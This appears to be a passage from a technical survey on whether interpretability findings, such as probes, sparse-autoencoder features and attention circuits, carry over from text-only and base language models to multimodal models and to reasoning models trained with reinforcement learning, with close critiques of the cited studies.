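To study retrieval heads, the researcher repeats the head search at every combination of length and position, saving only the attention rows for the generated tokens. Averaging the results too early would hide heads that work only at some lengths. Rosser and colleagues found that the heads whose attention was most concentrated on a few earlier passages differed by length. In the 100,000-token prompts, the researcher then masks the heads found at 1,000 tokens and, as a control, separately masks the same number of random heads from the same layers. If retrieval still works without the heads found at 1,000 tokens, the researcher masks those found at 100,000 tokens to test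 whether other heads perform retrieval at that length.

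## Models trained on images and text together

To study how images affect a model, researchers need a proxy that accepts images as well as text. Such proxies have been trained to handle images in different ways.

### Adding an encoder or training on both from the start

An adapted model starts as a finished text-only language model. Its developers add an image encoder, which divides a picture into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each. A small network called a projector converts these vectors to the size of the language model's token vectors. The language model processes them together with the text as one sequence, and further training teaches it to use them.

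A natively multimodal model is trained on images and text together from the start of pre-training, but definitions vary. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native pre-training as training one model from scratch on interleaved images and text, with the loss computed only on text tokens. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) also counts designs that feed an encoder's output into intermediate layers as native. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a native model must also generate images and can't use an encoder like CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

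| Model | Text-only training before images | How a picture enters | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Pixtral-12B | yes, a finished language model | encoder | text |
| Kimi K2.5 | yes, 15 trillion tokens as Kimi K2 | encoder that began as SigLIP, a CLIP-like model | text |
| Qwen3.5 | not stated at launch | encoder | text |
| Gemma 3 12B | no | pre-trained encoder | text |
| Gemma 4, other sizes | none reported | frozen encoder | text |
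| Gemma 4 12B | no | one matrix multiplication per patch | text |
| Chameleon, Emu3 | no | a fixed vocabulary of image tokens | text and images |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls the whole family natively multimodal, but only the 12B version has no separate encoder. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement describes "early text-vision fusion", and Qwen's model card for the 9B version uses similar wording. Neither description establishes whether the language model was trained from scratch.

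Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) also uses the word "native", although images were added only after K2's text-only training, roughly halfway through the total training. In a separate experiment, the team introduced images at the start, halfway through or after 80% of training, with the same total number of image tokens. Starting early gave the best result on five of six measures, but the differences were small. Text knowledge scores, for example, were 45.5, 43.9 and 43.1, from the earliest start to the latest. These scores don't show whether the models represented concepts differently.

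### Text findings in models that have seen images

Some findings from earlier sections come from models trained on images. Kramár and colleagues' probes worked on text prompts in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Lampinen and colleagues found a truthfulness direction in Gemma 3 27B, and Zeng and colleagues traced retrieval in Qwen3.5-9B. Training on images therefore doesn't prevent a model from having readable directions or retrieval circuits. But each group fitted its probes or searched for its circuit in the model it studied, so a direction copied from a text-only model might still fail in a model trained on images.

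Kimi K2 and K2.5 could be used to test whether a direction found in a text model still works after images are added to training. K2.5 started from K2's weights, so a researcher could try a K2 direction in K2.5 without first fitting a map between the two models. If the direction failed, the images might not be the reason, because K2.5 also had far more training.

The Kimi Team reports behavioural evidence that K2.5 uses some of the same skills for text and images. Fine-tuning it on text-only examples was enough to make it use tools on images, for tasks such as counting and locating objects. The team attributes this to the earlier joint training. But the text examples taught K2.5 to manipulate images through Python, so it may have mostly carried over programming skill.

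Reinforcement learning on image tasks also raised K2.5's score on GPQA-Diamond, a text-only science test, from 84.3% to 86.4%. More reinforcement learning on text might have done the same. Either way, image training can change how a model handles text, so a text probe fitted before this stage needs retesting afterward.

### How image information reaches the text

Serra and colleagues studied which tokens carry an image's content to the words that follow it. They compared two native models, Chameleon and Emu3, with four adapted ones: LLaVA, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. In all six, a special token marks the end of the image and can collect information from every patch because it comes after them.

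The researchers set the attention from text to this token to zero. In a separate test, they did the same for the image tokens before it. The table gives scores for answering questions about pictures, captioning them and naming the animal in them.

| Model | Text can't attend to | Questions (VQAv2) | Captions (MS-COCO) | Animals (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | – | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
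| | end-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | earlier image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | – | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| | earlier image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA | – | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| | earlier image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon, most of the information that passes from image to text goes through one token, which Serra and colleagues call a narrow gate. LLaVA barely uses this token and relies on the image tokens instead. It scored 0.00 on questions when much of its attention was blocked. This score is suspiciously low, since a model can guess many of the answers without seeing the picture. The blocking may have disrupted LLaVA's ability to answer at all.

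Emu3 fits the description less well. Serra and colleagues report that blocking the end-of-image token cut its performance by roughly half across tasks, but its question-answering score by only 16%. Blocking the other image tokens lowered that score more.

Patching gives stronger evidence because it changes the token's content without cutting off attention. Replacing the end-of-image vector for one animal with the vector for another made Chameleon prefer the new animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in 75%, but it didn't change LLaVA's answers.

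In Chameleon's middle and late layers, the last image token before the end marker received 66% to 86% of the text's attention to the image, but its vector contained almost no information about what the picture showed. Attention weights alone would therefore have been a misleading guide to which token carried that information.

It isn't clear which part of native training produces the gate. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained from scratch, generate images and use image tokens that encode low-level visual detail. Janus and VILA-U also generate images but started from text-only models, and neither has a gate, so generating images is not sufficient to produce one. Testing Gemma 3 12B would help separate the other two possible causes, training from scratch and low-level image tokens, because it was trained on images from the start but uses a higher-level encoder. Testing Gemma 4 12B could show whether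 a gate can form without image generation, because it receives raw patches but generates only text.

Serra and colleagues didn't test native models that represent images as continuous vectors, so their result doesn't cover Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 or Kimi K2.5. Later training can also remove a gate. When they fine-tuned a native model with the end-of-image token hidden from the text tokens, the model learned to use other image tokens instead, but ordinary fine-tuning left the gate in place.

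Qwen3.5 needs a different version of the blocking experiment. Most of its attention layers are linear, so image information can reach the text through their recurrent states even when a researcher sets every softmax weight from text to image to zero.

### Circuits for the same task in words and pictures

Even if image information reaches the text, the model may process it with different components from those it uses for text. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text and image versions of five tasks: counting objects, arithmetic, ordering objects by position, recalling facts and judging sentiment. For arithmetic, the model received "56 + 14" either as text or as an image of the written calculation.

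The models studied were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma's language model was trained on images from the start, so most of the evidence comes from language models that were adapted to images later.

For each task, they used gradients to estimate how much each attention head and neuron at each position affected the answer. They then defined the circuit as the smallest set of top-scoring components with a faithfulness above 80%. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct answer that remains when every component outside the circuit takes its activations from a prompt with a different answer.

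To compare two circuits, they divided the number of components in both by the number in either. They then corrected this overlap, $O$, using the overlap $O_r$ of random circuits of the same sizes:

$$\frac{O-O_r}{1-O_r}$$

They also swapped parts of the text and picture circuits to see whether one could do the other's job.

| Part of the prompt | Corrected overlap | Faithfulness after swapping |
|---|---|---|
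| The picture or its text equivalent | about 0% | falls to the level of random components |
| The question | 12% | changes little |
| The last token, where the model answers | 38% | changes little |

The components that process the question and produce the answer are therefore largely interchangeable between the two circuits, even though the circuits have few components in common. A researcher who carried over only a list of heads from a text circuit could miss this shared function. The components that process the picture, however, serve a different function from those that process the equivalent text.

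The overlap figures may understate the similarity between circuits, because picture circuits contained 15% of components on average and text circuits 7%. If one circuit has twice as many components as the other at some position, the uncorrected overlap there can't exceed 50%, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Images have more tokens, which explains some of the difference in size. Comparing circuits found from two halves of the same set of text prompts would show how much overlap to expect when the task and format are identical.

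Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models trained on images and text from the start still develop separate circuits for each. Results from Gemma 3 support this, but it is only one model, and its image encoder was trained separately. A model without an encoder, such as Gemma 4 12B, might use more of the same components for both.

They also found that image vectors become similar to text vectors only in later layers, after other tokens have attended to them. To test whether this delay hurts performance, they copied image vectors from a later layer into an earlier one. Accuracy on image tasks rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap with text. The same intervention usually helped less on text prompts, but the models were already more accurate on text and so had less room to improve.

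### Features for the word and the picture

In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations on text and found features that were also active on images. One was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. These examples show that an SAE can find shared features without training on images, but they don't show how common such features are.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on image patches and text tokens together. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which combines an image encoder with a language model. At layer 15, the features of an ordinary SAE scored 0.869 for consistency of meaning in text, but only 0.492 in images. For example, a feature for a park bench might also be active on the grass.

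Liao and colleagues modified an SAE to group neighbouring patches with similar attention patterns. It penalised features that covered only part of a group or were active across unrelated groups. The overlap between features and meaningful image regions rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Some of this gain is expected, because the penalty rewards features that fill regions. They also found more consistent meanings on the text side, where they applied no penalty. This is better evidence that some features are shared.

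A model can also represent the same concept along different directions for words and pictures. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trained separate SAEs on image and text embeddings from four CLIP-like models, matched features that were active on the same image-caption pairs, and compared their directions. Even closely matched features usually pointed in somewhat different directions. For a baseball feature, the cosine between the image and text directions was 0.58.

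If nothing else contributed to the score, a text probe with a cosine of 0.58 to the image direction would detect 58% of the image signal. A concept that scored 10 in text would score 5.8 in an equally strong image, so a probe with a threshold of 7 would miss it. Lee and colleagues also show mathematically that a large enough shared SAE tends to learn separate features for the two directions. Finding one feature for the word and another for the picture therefore doesn't mean the model treats them as unrelated concepts.

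CLIP-like models produce embeddings, not text, so these results are only indirect evidence about language models. Two SAEs trained on the same kind of input can also learn slightly different directions, and comparing two such SAEs would show how much of the difference comes from the SAEs themselves.

In early SAE work on newer native models, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 4 E2B, but only on image tokens and without a text prompt. Those activations can reveal visual features, but testing whether the features also respond to words would require text. Researchers could test this more easily in Gemma 3, because Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs and transcoders for the whole family, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes. They could run matching words and pictures through Gemma 3 12B and count the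 features active on both, with mismatched pairs as a control.

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) also lists work that uses transcoders to trace multimodal circuits and work that steers image processing with directions derived from text. It warns that some of the steering methods don't use SAEs, so their success isn't necessarily evidence for SAE features.

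### What to check first

A researcher with a finding from a text-only model should repeat the original text test in the multimodal model before testing with images. If the finding doesn't hold, image inputs can't be the cause, although image training or another difference between the models might be. If it holds and the model will only receive text, the researcher doesn't need an image test.

Otherwise, the next test should present the same content as typed text, as a screenshot of that text, and as a picture of what it describes. The screenshot is especially useful because it keeps the wording and changes only the input format. For a probe that detects harmful requests, the test set should also include harmless screenshots and pictures in the same style.

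The last token of the prompt is a sensible place to try the probe first, because Nikankin and colleagues found that the components there had similar functions for text and pictures. If the probe fails there, the researcher can try the end-of-image token and then the image patches, testing several layers at each position because image concepts may become readable in later layers than text concepts.

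A probe can also fail because all image vectors differ from text vectors by a roughly constant amount $\delta$. Its score then becomes

$$w\cdot(x+\delta)+b=(w\cdot x+b)+w\cdot\delta$$

so every image score shifts by the same amount. If the probe still ranks harmful images above harmless ones, changing the offset $b$ may be enough to fix it. If the ranking also fails, the researcher should refit the direction on images and test it on new ones. For a steering vector, the researcher should compare the effects of adding it at image tokens and at text tokens.

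## What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

Kimi K2.5 improved on a text-only test after image training, which suggests that reinforcement learning may affect more than the tasks it rewards. Many findings about a base model (one that has only been through pre-training) should still apply to the reasoning model made from it if reinforcement learning mostly changes how often the model uses its existing features and attention heads. If it rebuilds them instead, studying the base model will reveal little about the reasoning model.

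### One round of training

Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes several different answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer $i$ and gives it a reward $r_i$. In mathematics, it compares the final result with the known solution.
3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which is the distance of its reward from the group's average $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$: $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/s$.
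4. An update to the weights makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a correct result earns 1.0 and the requested format earns 0.2, as in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* by Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025). For four invented answers, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.51:

| Answer | Result | Format | Reward | Advantage |
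|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | as requested | 1.2 | +1.18 |
| 2 | correct | wrong | 1.0 | +0.78 |
| 3 | wrong | as requested | 0.2 | −0.78 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | 0 | −1.18 |

Every token in answer 1 has the same advantage, even if one of its steps was wrong, because the program checks only the result and the format. If all four results had been correct and only two answers had used the requested format, the advantages would have been +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update would then have made two correct answers less likely only because of their format. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

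Leaving out some safeguards, the update follows

$$\sum_i \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$ to question $q$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives it. The safeguards limit how far one round can change a token's probability and usually penalise drift from the starting model.

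Supervised fine-tuning, the usual comparison, uses the same formula, but every $A_i$ is 1 and the answers come from a stronger model instead of the model being trained. It can therefore push a model towards text the model would almost never have written, while GRPO directly rewards only answers the model already produces.

### Changes to the weights

Rajani and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct separately with GRPO and with fine-tuning, using the same school-level mathematics questions. The fine-tuned version learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. GRPO modestly raised scores on one mathematics test and slightly lowered them on another. Fine-tuning caused a larger gain on the first test and a larger loss on the second. It also reduced scores on most knowledge tests more than GRPO did.

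Rajani and colleagues then measured how far each weight matrix had moved. With both methods, the middle layers' query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, changed most. The value and output matrices, which determine what the head passes on, changed less. Rajani and colleagues suggest that GRPO may make heads attend to different tokens but pass on the same kind of information. If so, a finding about where a head attends is less likely to carry over than a finding about what it passes on. But the size of a weight change is a poor measure of its effect. When they fine-tuned only the query and key matrices, the model's score on the MATH-500 test fell below its starting level.

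Fine-tuning moved the weights much further than GRPO did, but it also used a learning rate 50 times as high (0.00005, compared with 0.000001). GRPO was unstable at higher rates, so the two rates couldn't be matched. The starting model had also already been through some reinforcement learning, which may have left GRPO less to change.

Rajani and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that reinforcement learning updates only a sparse part of the network. Rounding may explain some of this. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. A typical optimiser step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate. A change of 0.00005 would round to the neighbouring value, but a change of 0.000001 would be lost unless training kept a more precise copy of the weights. A count of unchanged weights may therefore reflect the learning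 rate as much as reinforcement learning.

### Drift in the activations

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. They trained one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and the other two to imitate correct solutions by Qwen3-32B, one with its long reasoning included and one without. They measured drift by projecting each layer's activations onto their two main directions of variation, averaging the positions over inputs and layers, and computing how far that average had moved from the base model's.

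| Model | Drift on mathematics | Drift on other reasoning | Drift on non-reasoning tasks | Score on non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | – | 45.7 |
| GRPO | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| Fine-tuned on long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuned without it | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

On mathematics, the model trained with GRPO drifted less than half as far as either fine-tuned version. Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the model's general structure, but their figures for non-reasoning tasks support this only weakly. On those tasks, GRPO and fine-tuning on long reasoning produced almost the same drift, yet the score rose with GRPO and fell by more than half with fine-tuning. This measure of drift therefore doesn't predict whether a model keeps its abilities.

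The fine-tuned models may also have forgotten less than the fall in scores suggests. They scored 2.3% and 3.3% on HaluEval, a yes/no test where guessing would give about 50%, so they probably failed to answer in the expected form.

### Fewer kinds of answer

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2026), Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each competition problem from released models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and grouped near-identical answers. On the AIME 2024 problems, the 1.5B base model gave an average of 4.4 distinct correct solutions and 88.2 distinct wrong ones. A version trained with reinforcement learning gave 3.3 correct and 46.1 wrong. A version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave 22.2 correct and 82.2 wrong. Further reinforcement learning on that version cut the wrong solutions to 22.6 and left the correct ones almost unchanged at 22.5.

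A more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers, which explains some of the drop in distinct wrong answers. The drop in distinct correct solutions from 4.4 to 3.3 is better evidence of narrowing, because higher accuracy should have increased that number.

The researchers also built a graph for each model and problem. They used a separate model to turn every sentence into a vector, then sorted the vectors into 2,000 clusters. Each cluster became a node, linked to the nodes that followed it in the answers. Reinforcement learning concentrated visits on fewer nodes. When the nodes were ranked by number of visits, visits fell with rank about 2.5 times as steeply after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning cut the steepness to about a third.

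These graphs describe sentences, so they can't show whether the model's internal features also became more concentrated. The released models were trained on different data, which makes this comparison looser than the other two.

### Shared and new features

A crosscoder can test whether training creates new features. It is an SAE that reads the activations of two models together and describes them with one set of features, but gives each feature a separate output direction for each model. If $d_k^{\text{base}}$ and $d_k^{\text{new}}$ are the two directions of feature $k$, the score

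$$\frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{new}}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}}\rVert_1+\lVert d_k^{\text{new}}\rVert_1}$$

is near 0.5 for a feature that both models use and near 1 for one that only the trained model uses.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, training each with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics data. Most features scored near 0.5 in every case. Fine-tuning added many features with scores above 0.8 and left others that only the base model used, while reinforcement learning produced few of either kind. A crosscoder trained jointly on the base model and both trained versions showed the same pattern, which also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

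Shi and colleagues also report that the 50 most distinctive features stayed much the same during fine-tuning but kept changing during reinforcement learning. This finding is less convincing because few features are far from 0.5, so small errors can reorder the top 50. Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note that separately trained crosscoders may learn different features.

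Their causal test began with questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right. They looked for features that were more active in the trained model on such questions in all five general-knowledge and science tests, and found 50 in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions. Forcing them on in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

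The choice of questions favours both results, because the trained model starts with every answer right and the base model with every answer wrong. Any disturbance can only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. On four-option questions, a base model guessing at random would be right about a quarter of the time, and four of the ten reported gains are no larger than that. Repeating the intervention on random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones.

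### Formatting features

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on the pooled activations of a starting model and all its later checkpoints, so they didn't have to match features between dictionaries. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, about ten features accounted for most of the change over 600 steps, and the largest changes were in the last layers. The strengthened features responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas, while the weakened ones responded to connecting text and to the things and units in the problem.

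The researchers scored each answer in three ways to separate reasoning from presentation. They also steered the starting model with the features that training had strengthened.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| After training | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |
| Before training, steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

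Accuracy as measured by the reward more than tripled, but the model found only slightly more correct answers. Steering the starting model reproduced this effect, so it mostly taught the model to present answers in the required way. Someone who compared features before and after this run and called the strengthened ones "reasoning features" would have mislabeled features related to paragraph breaks.

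In a longer run of 2,000 steps, the share of answers correct in any format rose from 0.300 to 0.408. If the test had 120 problems, as the scores suggest, that is 13 more problems solved. Du and colleagues also found a small set of arithmetic features that affected more than the format of answers. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing formatting features changed it by 0.008. But activating the arithmetic features in the starting model recovered only 0.06 of the gain of about 0.34 from training. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answers but faded during the starting model's, so activating them by a fixed amount may be a poor substitute for what training changed.

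Du and colleagues established these causal effects only in the 1.5B model. Similar tests at 3B and 7B were inconclusive, although the formatting features also grew stronger in those models.

### Information that was already there

A model can become more accurate without any change in what a probe can decode. Nagar and Tan (2026) showed this in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, where they used GRPO to train three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe. After training, the models chose the best move 27% to 76% of the time, depending on the model and set-up. Before training, they did so at most 8% of the time, even when forced to use the required format.

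Before training, probes on the best model's residual stream could already identify whose turn it was and the stage of the game perfectly. Probes for harder properties, such as whether a player had to block, had room to improve, but their scores changed by at most 0.005. The models therefore became better at using information that was already present.

Nagar and Tan also argue that training reorganised the middle layers around the stage of the game. They based this on t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The axes of these plots have no fixed meaning, so the stable probe scores are stronger evidence than the changes in the plots.

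Patching showed that the move becomes fixed at the answer position late in the model. Replacing the activation there in layer 25 of 28 with one from a different board switched the model to that board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 for an unrelated board. The same patch in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. The earlier layers may still contribute at other positions, before the result reaches the answer token.

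### Attention heads and connections

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) summarises circuit studies. One found that fine-tuning and distillation produced many new attention heads that contributed to reasoning, while the reinforcement learning method GRPO activated far fewer, and the set of active heads kept changing. Another found that which layers matter most for mathematics is largely fixed after pre-training. A list of important heads from a base model should therefore remain more accurate after GRPO than after fine-tuning, though it may miss some heads in either case.

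The connections between parts may change more than the parts do. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four pairs of released 7B models, using gradients to estimate how much each connection between layers mattered when both models in a pair solved the same problem. After GRPO or PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, connections usually became stronger, and importance was spread more evenly over them. In one GRPO pair, the average strength rose by 4% to 19% on one dataset but fell in three of four settings on another.

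A pair trained with DPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers without sampling new ones, didn't show a consistent increase. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the method, but this pair was the only one trained with DPO and came from a different model family. A circuit found in a base model may need retesting after GRPO even if all its heads survive, because other routes could now carry more of the effect.

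### Selecting old abilities or building new ones

The best direct evidence for selection comes from repeated sampling. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the original model 64 times per problem, it solved all 29. Studies of released distilled models also suggest that base models have reasoning skills but don't use them at the right times.

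These were easy problems, though, and the original model already solved them in 23.5% of single attempts. Results on harder problems are less one-sided. On GSM8K, showing the starting model a few worked examples raised its score from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the 0.760 it reached through reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score from 0.360 to only 0.452, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.614. Hu and colleagues also describe work in which long reinforcement learning produced solutions the base model never did, and experiments in which models that had first learned basic skills learned to combine them in new ways.

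For most of the small models here, selection explains more of the evidence, but a reasoning model may still behave differently from its base model. If training makes a rarely used feature active in every answer, a monitor's false-alarm rate, the effect of steering and the list of important attention heads can all change even if the feature's direction stays the same.

The models in these controlled experiments are all dense and have at most 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the training is on mathematics. The runs are also short. In Du and colleagues' 600-step run, about 86% of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, so a short experiment mostly captures the model learning the format. Frontier developers train for far longer and on a wider range of tasks. Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3-14B gives some idea of the difference. Its drift from the base model on mathematics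 was 40.4, nearly five times that of Huan and colleagues' GRPO version, although Alibaba's training included more than reinforcement learning.

### What to recheck first

Du and colleagues, like Nagar and Tan, measured features mainly at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning begins. A researcher who wants to use a base model's SAE or probe on a reasoning model should therefore start with the reasoning text. For an SAE, the simplest measure is the share of variance it fails to explain:

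$$\frac{\sum\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. In Du and colleagues' study, this share rose only from 0.521 to 0.539 during training. That is weak reassurance, because their SAE had learned from the later checkpoints too, and because it missed half the variance from the start. A new feature could lie in the missing half.

Running the same two sets of text through both models separates the effect of new weights from that of new text. The numbers here are invented:

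| Unexplained variance | Ordinary text | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Reasoning model | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The new weights add only 0.02, while the reasoning text adds 0.13 even in the base model. So the SAE needs training on reasoning text, and reinforcement learning has changed the features little. If the two effects were reversed, the researcher would need a new SAE trained on the reasoning model.

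The same comparison works for a probe, with accuracy in place of unexplained variance. The researcher should test it at the end of the prompt, at several points in the reasoning and at the start of the answer. The researcher should also choose labels carefully, because a reasoning model often writes down a false statement in order to reject it. A truthfulness probe that marks such a statement as false may be working properly even when the final answer is right.

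## Choosing between distilled and reinforcement-learned reasoning models

In the same-base experiments above, imitation usually changed a model more than reinforcement learning did. Many studies of "reasoning models" use small models that learned to reason by imitating a larger model's text. Their findings may describe the effects of imitation, and may not hold in a frontier system whose developer relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

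### Training histories

The table summarises the developers' reports and model cards.

| Model | Starting point | Training for long reasoning | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations, 1.5B to 70B | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models | fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1 | distilled |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base | imitation of larger Qwen3 models | distilled |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | "cold start", then reinforcement learning | both |
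| gpt-oss-20b | unreleased base model | supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | both |
| OLMo 3 Think, 7B and 32B | OLMo 3 base models | fine-tuning on other models' reasoning, preference training, then reinforcement learning | both |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 0.5B to 32B | Qwen2.5 base models | reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning only |
| OLMo 3 RL-Zero, 7B | OLMo 3 7B base model | reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning only |

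Qwen3-8B is the easiest to misclassify as reinforcement-learned. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes a four-stage recipe that includes reinforcement learning, but Alibaba used it only for Qwen3-32B and the 235-billion-parameter flagship. It distilled the smaller models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, from those two. It first trained them on the larger models' answers, then trained them to match the larger models' next-token probabilities on text the smaller models had generated.

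Three of the entries combine imitation or supervised training with reinforcement learning. OpenAI never released the base model of gpt-oss-20b, so outsiders can't compare the model before and after this training. QwQ-32B had a "cold start", which usually means fine-tuning on some examples of long reasoning, but Alibaba hasn't published the full details, as Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. OLMo 3 Think is much better documented because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the training data and the weights from each stage.

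Only Open-Reasoner-Zero and OLMo 3 RL-Zero went straight from a base model to reinforcement learning. But even a base model may have been trained on long reasoning. For example, the Allen Institute included reasoning traces late in OLMo 3's pre-training.

### Steering a base model through a reasoning chain

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether a base model can already perform the steps of a long reasoning chain if a reasoning model decides when to use them. The method has four steps:

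1. Collect a reasoning model's answers to 12,102 exam questions, split them into sentences, and average the activations over each sentence.
2. Train a very small SAE on these averages. It has 5 to 50 features instead of many thousands, and at most three can be active for one sentence. Each feature therefore works like a category of reasoning step, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result.
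3. For each category, optimise a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next sentence and less likely to write its own. Also train one general "bias" vector on randomly chosen reasoning text.
4. Let the base model write the answer while the reasoning model reads along. At each token, the SAE picks the strongest category from the reasoning model's activations, and the base model receives the matching vector. Try several strengths and keep the token that the reasoning model finds most likely.

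The result is a hybrid model in which the base model's weights never change. The main measure is the share of the accuracy gap that it closes:

$$\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning model}-\text{base}}$$

In the October 2025 version, these were the results on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
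|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The last two rows use the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, but its score differs by four points between them, so small differences in recovery mean little. Recovery is even less stable on the easier GSM8K test, where the gap for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was only 2.2 points.

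The QwQ-32B hybrid steered only 12% of tokens. In the control runs, the base model scored 76.8% with the bias vector alone, so a general push towards reasoning text accounted for 13.4 of the 21 points gained. Choosing categories at random gave 77.8%, and replacing the category vectors with random ones gave 77.2%. Correct timing therefore added 6.6 points, a little over a quarter of the full gap, so it clearly helps, but the paper's title overstates its effect.

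The reasoning model helps the hybrid with more than timing, because it also chooses among the candidate tokens in step 4. The random-vector control scored almost the same as the bias vector alone, which partly addresses this concern, assuming the control kept the same selection step. A more direct control would let the reasoning model choose among tokens sampled from the unsteered base model.

### From one conclusion to two

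In the October version, Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reasoning models in general acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pre-training, and that post-training teaches them when to use those mechanisms. They suggested that this might also explain why distillation works so well. But four of their five reasoning models were distilled, and the best result came from QwQ-32B, the only one that wasn't.

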